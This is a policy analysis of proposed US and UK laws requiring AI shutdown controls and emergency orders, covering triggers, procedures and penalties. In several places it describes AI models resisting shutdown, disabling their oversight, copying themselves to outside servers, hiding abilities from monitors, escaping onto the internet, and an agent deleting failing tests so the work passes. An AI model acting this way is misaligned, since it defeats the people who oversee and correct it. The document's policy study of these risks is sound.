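The revenue test may not work for new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the test as applying to the particular system. If so, a model released in June would have no revenue from the previous year and would be exempt until at least the following January. By contrast, the Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The words "such technology" might instead refer to all of a company's covered systems combined, which would bring a large developer's newest model under the law immediately.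 That would make more sense because people know least about how a new model behaves, but the draft is unclear.

The draft also requires a company to be able to shut down "such technology" without limiting this to copies the company controls, a problem that California's legislature had solved. If the duty extended to downloaded copies, a company that sells a hosted model and also publishes the weights could not comply.

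The Secretary could correct this by rule. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Relevant factors include the burden on small businesses, how a company makes its weights available, and abilities that matter for national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

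Annual updates would let the law adjust as computing gets cheaper, which SB 1047's fixed dollar threshold could not do without new legislation. But the draft doesn't make $100 million or $500 million a minimum, so a rule could extend the duty to much smaller companies, or exempt most of the large ones, without a vote in Congress.

The draft fixes the list of covered incidents in the statute, so a Secretary who wanted a broader reason to intervene would have to ask Congress for one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, contrary to the draft, that the agency would also determine which incidents the law covers.

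### What a company would have to be able to do

Under the draft, the Secretary must require each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk;
- shut the system down.

SB 1047 did not require narrow controls such as the ability to suspend one user or pattern of use. A company might use such a control to block repeated attempts to find flaws in power-station software without affecting its other customers.

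The draft does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference and cutting off its users. It never mentions training, though that could be the difference. A model still in training usually has no outside customers, so the bill would not normally cover it. The bill would therefore have had little effect on the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer.

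The draft would require a company to "maintain" a shutdown capability but not to prove that it works. Officials would check a shutdown only after ordering one. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, its staff discovered the fault during a real incident. A rule could require drills to find such faults earlier. The agency would also publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due.

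### The graduated response

The draft tells the Secretary to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The unusual term "deployment corrections" appears to come from a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Deployment corrections* uses the term for the measures a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. These range from blocking individual users, to limiting speed, functions or permitted uses, to withdrawing or destroying the model.

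In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. This makes long-running agents practical, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls.

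In another case, attackers get around a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model available only to approved customers but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model completely, fixes and tests it, and restores service. Even a well-prepared company may have no safe option short of a full shutdown.

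O'Brien and colleagues wanted narrower options partly because companies hesitate to withdraw a model once customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people had built anything on them. They propose targeted measures to "lower the barrier" to acting as a precaution. This helps companies, which may lose customers and money by acting. Officials do not bear that loss, so lowering the barrier for them could encourage unnecessary orders.

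The draft adopts only part of the paper's approach.

| Measure in *Deployment corrections* | Treatment in the draft bill |
|---|---|
| Blocking particular users | Companies must be able to do it |
| Shutting the model down | Companies must be able to do it |
| Limiting how much people can use the model | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Disabling a function | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
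| Moving customers to a backup or earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Keeping the service open for approved customers | Not mentioned |
| Repairing the model and restoring service | Not mentioned |

The graduated response is therefore weaker than some descriptions of the bill suggest. Lieu's office says companies would have to be able to throttle their systems. *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an explainer from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, adds the ability to disable individual functions. The draft does not explicitly require either. A Secretary could consider both, decide they were too difficult to specify, and issue a rule requiring only the four abilities the draft lists.

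This matters most for the ability to disable a function, which is often harder to build than a full shutdown but is the control most likely to make a shutdown unnecessary. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, adds that such measures depend on continuous monitoring and thresholds for action, neither of which the draft explicitly requires.

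### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a system;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
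- a loss-of-control scenario.

The draft sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

This definition could cover trivial events. If a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, for example, the agent might delete the tests that fail. The agent has then pursued a goal that the programmer did not intend, so on a literal reading the deletion is a loss of control, even if the programmer restores the tests a minute later. Many people use agents for such work, so a Secretary looking for an incident would probably find one.

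It still makes sense to act before anyone suffers harm, because a system that disables its monitoring may do its worst damage later, when it is harder to stop. In controlled tests, some models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown, according to a Future of Life Institute statement that Rep. Ted Lieu's office published. The bill could keep an early trigger but exclude trivial cases by also requiring a credible risk of serious harm.

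The bill does not count behaviour during red-teaming or "other structured testing" as an incident. Without this exception, developers might avoid tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour, because a bad result could lead to a shutdown order. But the exception makes it doubtful that the bill would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would have covered the attack.

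The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped onto the internet, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the draft does not define other structured testing. Nearly all the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI did not offer to customers. The government would have a better argument for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model would still have to meet the revenue test.

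The June case fits the bill's terms even less well. Officials feared what foreign intelligence services might do with Anthropic's models, but feared future misuse is not a covered incident. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises it for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the draft, such a risk is relevant to the graduated response, but the Secretary cannot issue an order until an incident has occurred.

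The draft also does not change the Commerce Department's export powers. If officials could not find a covered incident, they could still try to stop a model with another letter like the one Anthropic received.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose hospitals, freight companies and thousands of other businesses use the same hosted model. At one freight company, an agent running on the model switches off the software that records its actions. The Secretary could treat this as a loss of control, because the agent has subverted a monitoring mechanism.

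Before making that finding, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree. The draft sets no standard of evidence and does not require the Secretary to hear from the company first.

The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suspending the freight company's account might be enough, or the developer might have to stop all agents until it understands the fault. The developer carries out the order itself. Anadolu notes that the bill would not give the department direct access to companies' servers.

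As soon as practicable, the developer must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). It must also notify users and operators of the order and its likely effects on them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. But the draft doesn't require a warning before the cut-off. A hospital might first learn of the order when its scheduling software stops working. If the hospital bought that software from another company, the developer may not know that the hospital uses the model.

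Officials must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the finding behind the order and the actions ordered. The draft sets no deadline for this report and does not require it to be made public. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might have little evidence for judging the order.

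If the order arrives at noon on Monday, the developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order remains in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer therefore has an answer, or a refusal by silence, no later than

2 days + 5 days = 7 days

after the order.

The developer also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The draft does not require waiting for the Secretary's answer, so a developer could be in court within days. The draft does not prohibit the court from suspending the order during the case, and it sets no deadline for a ruling.

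Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June. But the draft gives these rights only to the company that receives the order, so the hospital would have none of them. It might try to sue under other laws, as Legion did over the June order.

### How narrow an order would be

The proportionality requirement is the draft's main protection against an unnecessarily broad order. If one account caused the incident and the developer could safely isolate it, a court would have good grounds to reject a shutdown for everyone. But under the draft, proportionality depends on the nature and immediacy of the incident, with no mention of the harm an order would do to customers. The draft also doesn't require the Secretary to try or rule out milder measures first.

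The draft tells the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rule on shutdown capabilities, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this instruction. The Secretary could therefore order a model shut down in an emergency without checking whether hospitals or electricity companies depend on it. A court might consider such disruption as part of proportionality, though the text gives it little guidance.

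An order "may include" any of the four actions that companies must be able to take, which suggests that it may also include others. The Secretary might rely on this wording to order a developer to disable a function or perhaps pause further training of a released model. A developer could reasonably contest an order to pause training, because the draft lists no power over training.

A company must be able to suspend any user the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of any law, or a violation of the company's terms of service. This raises a separate concern because terms of service can cover matters unrelated to safety. If a company's terms banned automated political messages, for example, the Secretary could identify a campaign group as likely to break them.

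Under the draft, the Secretary could order the company to suspend the identified group only after an incident, and the order would have to be proportionate. An order unrelated to the incident should fail in court. But a company might comply with an informal request because it wants to avoid a dispute with its regulator. The bill would give the group no right to be notified of the request or to challenge it. Limiting the clause to a risk of covered incidents would reduce this danger without weakening the emergency power.

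### How an order would end

The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The Secretary does not have to review the order after any set period or explain why it should continue. If the Secretary refuses to reconsider or does not reply, the order stays in force until the Secretary changes it or a court overturns it.

The 48-hour limit for a petition makes this worse. A developer that took two weeks to find and fix a fault could no longer use the petition procedure to show that the danger had passed. Anthropic's new classifier was part of the case for restoring Fable 5 in June, more than two weeks after the shutdown. A court could overturn an order that was wrong from the start but would be less likely to help a company that had since fixed a real fault, because courts usually judge an official's decision on the evidence available when it was made.

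Preserving the weights makes a restart technically possible, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough to permit one, who should test the repair, or how quickly officials must respond. *Deployment corrections* treats recovery as a stage that developers should plan in advance. The drafters could have planned for recovery too, for instance by making an order lapse after 14 days unless the Secretary renews it with reasons, and by letting the company apply again when it has new evidence.

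### The penalty for disobeying

A company that violates an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the comparison is

$500 million ÷ 365 = about $1.37 million of revenue a day,

$20 million ÷ $1.37 million = about 15.

The maximum penalty would therefore be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, the same penalty would be about a ninth of daily revenue. It would equal one day's revenue for a company earning about $7.3 billion a year.

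A smaller company would have to obey even an order it considered unjustified, because a few weeks of penalties could exceed a year's revenue. A much larger one might find it cheaper to pay than to take its main product offline. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and defying a court is far riskier than paying a daily penalty.

Other violations, such as not having the required controls, carry a maximum penalty of $2 million a day. This is tougher than SB 1047, under which a developer without a shutdown capability would generally have paid no penalty until harm occurred or became imminent.

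One exception could undermine both penalties. The draft does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. For example, a developer could receive a valid order, find that its shutdown controls fail, and repair them 29 days later. Read literally, the exception would protect the company from any penalty, even though the model kept running during the emergency. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could easily prevent the problem by excluding emergency orders from the exception.

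### The case for and against the bill

Supporters' strongest argument is for the duty to maintain controls. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. This fairly describes the main American AI safety laws, since neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a shutdown capability. The duty would be useful even if no official ever issued an order, because a company's own engineers will often be the first to see a problem.

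Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another group supporting the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes and predicts that companies with good controls will win customers and release products faster. Some cautious customers may well prefer such companies, but if the commercial benefit were this clear, companies would have a strong reason to build the controls without a law.

The bill's main published critic is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to stop a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his point. It was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so the Secretary could not have known which company to send an order to. An order might do more good against a danger that lasts for weeks, or when a company knows about a problem and refuses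 to act.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. This worry has some basis, because under the draft a company could comply on paper with controls it had never tested. But no federal minimum exists now, and he offers no evidence that companies currently compete on their ability to stop a model. Requiring shutdown drills would address his objection better than having no law.

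More broadly, he predicts that officials are more likely to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems than to solve an emergency with it. The broad definition of loss of control, the clause on risky users and the lack of an expiry date all make misuse easier. The bill does limit misuse by requiring an incident and a proportionate response. These limits are stronger than those Anthropic could rely on in June, but they would protect companies only if officials used this law instead of export controls.

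TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes a more practical concern, that developers may find a kill switch difficult to implement. This seems overstated for a full shutdown of a hosted model, since Anthropic took two models offline in less than five hours. The concern is more convincing for narrow controls, which is a reason to take longer to phase those in than the 90 days the draft allows for writing the rule.

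### Where the bill stood in December 2026

By late October, ten Democrats and two Republicans had cosponsored the bill. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, the bill will lapse and a member will have to introduce it again.

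The bill's sponsors will have more influence in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

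President Trump could still veto the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Democrats hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) forecasts that bipartisan interest could make some AI laws possible, but that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

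On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. A required kill switch was one of several proposals, along with independent evaluations and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state AI laws. The draft of Lieu's bill leaves state safety laws in place, and he has said he would reject federal standards that prevented states from going further. If negotiators put the shutdown duty into a larger package, the dispute over state laws could delay it.

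## The AI Emergency Button Act and the FRONTIER Act

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build shutdown controls and let the government order their use. Two other 2026 bills each do only one of these things. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but let the company decide when to use it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, but it does not explicitly require the developer to prepare a way to stop the model.

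### Kennedy's switch

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the Senate on 16 September that any advanced AI model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch". According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it. He worried that, in the worst case, a model that could improve itself might escape effective human control.

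This description makes clear who would press the button, but a workable law also needs to define "advanced" and "sold". A duty that depends on a sale might not cover a model whose weights the developer gives away, or one that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The required standard matters as much. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes mechanisms to "either slow down or halt" a company's own agents, but a developer that could only slow its agents down would be poorly prepared for one that was deleting a customer's files. A duty would also need a meaningful penalty and a way to check that the switch works, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed when needed in September.

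### The exchange with Rand Paul

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate act quickly but fails if a single senator objects. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Josh Hawley's AI safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could cover ordinary software throughout the economy, including search engines, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis".

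A clear threshold would resolve most of this. Companies that sell prescription software often rent access to a model that a large developer hosts. If the duty fell only on that developer, neither the software company nor the doctor would have to build a shutdown mechanism. SB 1047 set such a threshold at 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. Without one, a small firm that trained its own prescription-checking model would not know whether the law applied to it.

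But even with a threshold, the prescription checks would stop if the large developer stopped its model, so the software company would still need a fallback. The European Union has partly answered yes to Paul's question, since Article 14 of its AI Act is due to apply to high-risk medical devices from August 2028.

Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called the bill imperfect but necessary and complained that lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

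Congress's record supports Kennedy's impatience. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met technology executives three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress had passed no guardrails on AI development since. Kennedy told Fox that his fellow Republican senators had "no appetite" for acting.

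Paul's complaint about the procedure was nevertheless reasonable. He said the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, without hearing from people who work in it. California's experience with SB 1047 supports him. An early version of the bill's shutdown clause arguably covered copies of a model on other people's computers, and a committee narrowed it. A few weeks of hearings on Kennedy's bill would have served both senators better than a same-day vote or a general study of superintelligence.

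Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title on 24 September. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the same central duty to install an emergency kill switch. It refers to "artificial intelligence developers" in general, whereas Kennedy spoke of advanced models. A press release is weak evidence of a bill's scope, but Paul's objection would be much stronger against Kean's bill if it applied to all developers.

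### Whom the FRONTIER Act could stop

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Most of it concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. The emergency power is in section 8 of the sponsors' 22 July draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

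Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". That is true of its auditing rules, which apply in full only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But the Secretary could issue an emergency order to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's revenue or spending and even if the model has not yet earned anything.

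The power covers development and internal use as well as release to customers, so an order could halt a training run or an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer might argue that the draft doesn't cover an unfinished model, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power and that somebody uses or offers in commerce. A court would probably resist that argument, because under that reading the power over development would rarely apply.

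### The trigger

The Secretary must find that work on a model, or its use, presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

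- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Officials could act before anything has gone wrong, based on a test result or intelligence about an attacker's plans. This suits dangers that nobody could contain after the fact. Officials must foresee a high level of harm, so an agent that deleted some failing software tests would fall far short of the threshold.

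The draft defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the word "imminent" narrows the definition less than it seems to. A risk can be present today even if the harm would come years from now. Read literally, the definition would cover almost any catastrophic risk that currently exists. A court would probably expect some urgency, given that Congress had called these emergency orders, but it would be safer to require that the harm itself could occur soon.

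The June order against Anthropic shows how hard the rest of the definition could be to apply. Officials feared that a jailbreak made Fable 5 useful as a cyberweapon, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. The draft excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would therefore not satisfy this exclusion. Anthropic could still argue that help from a model open to everyone is "publicly available" and so does not count as weapons assistance. The two clauses support different conclusions, and lawmakers should choose between them before an emergency.

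Anthropic would have a better argument about scale, because the Secretary would have to explain how a few vulnerabilities could foreseeably lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

### From a provisional order to a court

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary may skip these steps if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the same department, who cannot block the order.

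| Step | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends Congress a copy of the order | 3 days after issuing it |
| Developer applies for an expedited hearing | 10 days after receiving the provisional order |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after receiving the application |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the developer receives it, at the latest |
| Final order lapses | 90 days after issue, unless the Secretary renews it |
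| Secretary answers a request to lift the order | 14 days after receiving it |

A developer gains by asking for a hearing immediately. A provisional order lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing, unless a final order has replaced it. If the developer applies on the first day and the Secretary meets the deadline, the provisional order can last no longer than

30 + 7 = 37 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it, whereas Anthropic received no specific evidence with the June letter. The Secretary may, however, choose the hearing officer.

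A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also come with a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The longest possible suspension before the first renewal is

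45 + 90 = 135 days.

A developer can seek ordinary judicial review only after a final order. It does so by suing in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court may overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

Until then, courts can hear only constitutional claims. This is the weakest part of the procedure. Anthropic's models were offline for about eighteen days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end under a provisional order. Legion, the customer that sued on the eleventh day, would have had no ordinary claim to bring. If the Secretary never issues a final order, apparently no court can ever decide whether the provisional one was lawful under the Act. The Secretary could not simply repeat it, because a second provisional order against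 the same activity needs materially different facts. But a single suspension of 45 days could do a great deal of damage. In the earlier illustration of a training run on rented chips, it would cost

45 × $2.4 million = $108 million

in idle machines. A right to ask a judge for temporary relief after a week or so would cost the government little.

### How an order ends

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. A developer can apply to have it lifted at any time, and again when it has new evidence. A company that fixes a fault in the third week fares much better under these rules than under the AI Kill Switch Act's 48-hour limit on petitions.

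Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular people, uses or means of access, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards, but it does not require the Secretary to choose such an order over a complete suspension. The rules on lifting an order also make up for this omission, because the Secretary must lift any part that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. If only a model's help with hacking is dangerous, the developer could demand the return of translation and bookkeeping within two weeks.

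Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. This stops a developer from avoiding an order by making a trivial change to the model. A suspension could also delay the developer's next generation of models if they are trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

The draft leaves technical reversibility largely to the developer, since Section 8 doesn't require developers to keep weights or logs. The section doesn't mention deletion either, and a power to suspend or restrict a model hardly extends to destroying it, so the weights would probably survive.

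### Penalties and overcompliance

Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day, which is half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act and would be modest for the biggest companies. The criminal penalties matter more, because an executive might accept a daily fine as a business expense but not a prison sentence. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison.

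These penalties also encourage developers to shut down more than an order requires. A developer that leaves a prohibited use running risks a fine, and its executives risk prosecution if prosecutors think they left it running on purpose. Section 8 imposes no penalty for cutting off customers the order would have allowed to stay. A developer unsure of its filters will tend to shut down everything, much as Anthropic did in June.

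### The missing duty to prepare

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to build a shutdown capability, but it describes provisions that could create one indirectly. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical incidents, including a loss of control. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these frameworks and could probably use them to demand shutdown controls and regular drills.

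The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private auditor with continuous access to their records. The auditor could recommend better controls, and would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the government a source of technical evidence other than the developer or, as in June, a chief executive's phone call. Smaller developers would have neither duty, although they are the least likely to have good controls and could still receive an emergency order.

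Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new containment provisions after the Hugging Face attack. Containment usually means keeping a model inside a test environment, which is useful but different from being able to stop the model once it has escaped.

The draft would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for frontier AI. California therefore could not revive its 2025 proposal to make developers disclose whether they can shut a model down. But a state law requiring developers to have that ability would probably survive, because it would fall outside those three subjects.

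### A company's switch or an official's order

The case for leaving the decision to the company is that its engineers usually notice a problem first and can act in minutes. They also have no political reason to silence a model. But the company loses money by shutting a model down, while other people may bear most of the damage if the model keeps running.

Consider a developer that finds a fault in a popular model, with invented figures. A three-day shutdown would cost it $30 million. Its engineers see a 2 percent chance that leaving the model running would cause $5 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is

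2% × $5 billion = $100 million,

so a shutdown is clearly worthwhile. But if the company expects to pay only a fifth of any damage, perhaps because victims will struggle to prove the cause, its own expected loss is $20 million. It saves money by leaving the switch alone.

Companies do not always reason like this. Last summer, OpenAI paused training at considerable expense without being ordered to, though it did not have to cut off paying customers. Companies can also fail to use a switch for reasons other than money. In June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they misjudged the danger. An official would have known less and might not have judged the danger any better.

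SB 1047 offered a middle course by requiring the company to write down its shutdown conditions in advance and then follow them. That would improve on Kennedy's approach without giving officials a new power. Stronger liability would also help, because the company would have to pay for more of the damage its models caused.

It is also doubtful that a company-held switch would keep officials out. Requiring developers to install one would leave officials' existing powers intact, and Lutnick got two models taken offline without relying on an AI law. The FRONTIER Act could restrain officials more, even though it would give them an explicit power that a switch requirement would not. Its section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable,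 and the developer could sue.

This protection applies only if officials rely at least substantially on a risk of catastrophe. A future Secretary could use export law again by describing a danger as serious but less than catastrophic. The developer would then have fewer rights against an order with a weaker justification. Congress could close this gap by extending the same procedure to any emergency restriction imposed on a model for reasons of safety or national security.

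Passing both bills would not guarantee narrow orders. The New York Sun quotes Kennedy as calling a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off". A developer with only a shut-off could obey an order for complete suspension within minutes, but not an order to block only requests for help with cyberattacks. To obey the flexible orders that section 8 allows, it would need narrower controls, tested before the Secretary's letter arrives.

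## The proposed UK power to shut down data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running there, in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment in advance and practise using it. The American bills instead direct orders to the company behind a model. The government rejected the idea, and neither Sobel's version nor a later one in the House of Lords had become law by December 2026.

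The Bill updates Britain's cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres above a certain size. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 1 megawatt of computing equipment for a standalone site and 10 megawatts for a site that serves only its owner. Sobel's clause borrowed the Bill's definition of a data centre, so the same thresholds would probably have applied. If each AI chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a company could run

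9,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 = 6,000 chips

in a private 9-megawatt site that the rules did not cover. That is too few for the largest training runs but plenty for running a dangerous model. Kanishka Narayan, a minister, told MPs in February that capacity serves as a proxy for how essential a site is. He added that separate rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

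### What would have counted as an emergency

The text of new clause 12, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), did not create the shutdown power directly. It allowed the Secretary of State to create it through regulations, which would have filled in much of the detail. The minister could then have ordered a shutdown with reasonable grounds to believe that:

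- there was a security or operational compromise of one or more computer systems covered by the Bill;
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Under these terms, a minister could have acted before anyone was hurt, but only once something had gone wrong. A worrying test result would not have been enough, although it could be under the FRONTIER Act. A court could have checked whether the minister had reasonable grounds, whereas the draft AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard of evidence. The AI system would not have had to act by itself, because the power also covered human attackers using AI and accidents, such as faulty software disrupting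 ambulance services across a region.

The clause covered an AI system only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This could have excluded an obvious case, in which a criminal group rents machines in a British data centre and runs a private copy of a model to attack the electricity network. Nobody else can use that copy, so on a literal reading the attack would not count as an emergency under the clause, however much damage it did.

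### What operators would have had to prepare

Regulations under the clause would have had to require operators of data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order. Operators would also have had to provide secure communication channels for the minister and hold regular exercises to confirm that they could receive an order safely and carry it out.

The exercises are the best part of the proposal. In September, OpenAI did not discover that an automatic stop did not work until an agent had already reached the internet, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not explicitly require a company to test its controls. A drill would also show which tenants lost their service unexpectedly. But the clause required operators to practise only obeying an order, not restoring service or isolating one tenant while the others carried on.

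The secure channel would have carried an instruction to the operator's staff, who would normally have shut the site down. It would still have been an attractive target, because a forged order could take the whole site offline. MPs discussed a similar danger in the same debate as Sobel's clause, and one pointed out that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

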